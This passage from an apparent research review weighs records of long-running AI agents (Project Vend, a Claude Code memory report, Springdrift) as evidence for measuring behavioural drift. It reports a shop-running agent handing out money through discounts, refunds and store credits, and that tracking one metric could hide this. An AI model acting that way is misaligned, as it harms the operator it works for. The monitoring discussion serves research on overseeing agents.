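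Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which another agent acted as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Someone who tracked only discounts would have concluded that the agent had stopped giving money away. The cause of the fall is also uncertain, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts during this phase, and staff grew tired of asking for discounts. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within a year the project had led to AI-run stores and cafés. A drift curve spanning these changes would mostly reflect the changes themselves. The accounts could supply a drift rate or plateau only for periods when the setup stayed fixed.

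*Memory as Infrastructure* has the longest coding record, covering eight months of continuous work with Claude Code from January 2026. Monitoring covered only the last two months and counted 90 session boundaries. The onset of any drift in the first six months is therefore lost unless researchers can reconstruct it from old transcripts. The operator and the agent wrote the report about their own system, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

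*Springdrift* (2026) shows how to avoid such gaps. It describes a 23-day deployment of a system for running persistent agents, with logs detailed enough to reconstruct individual decisions afterwards. If an operator kept logs like these for several agents over six months and regularly copied each agent's saved state, researchers could add the probes later, as Ding and colleagues did with sessions that lasted hours.
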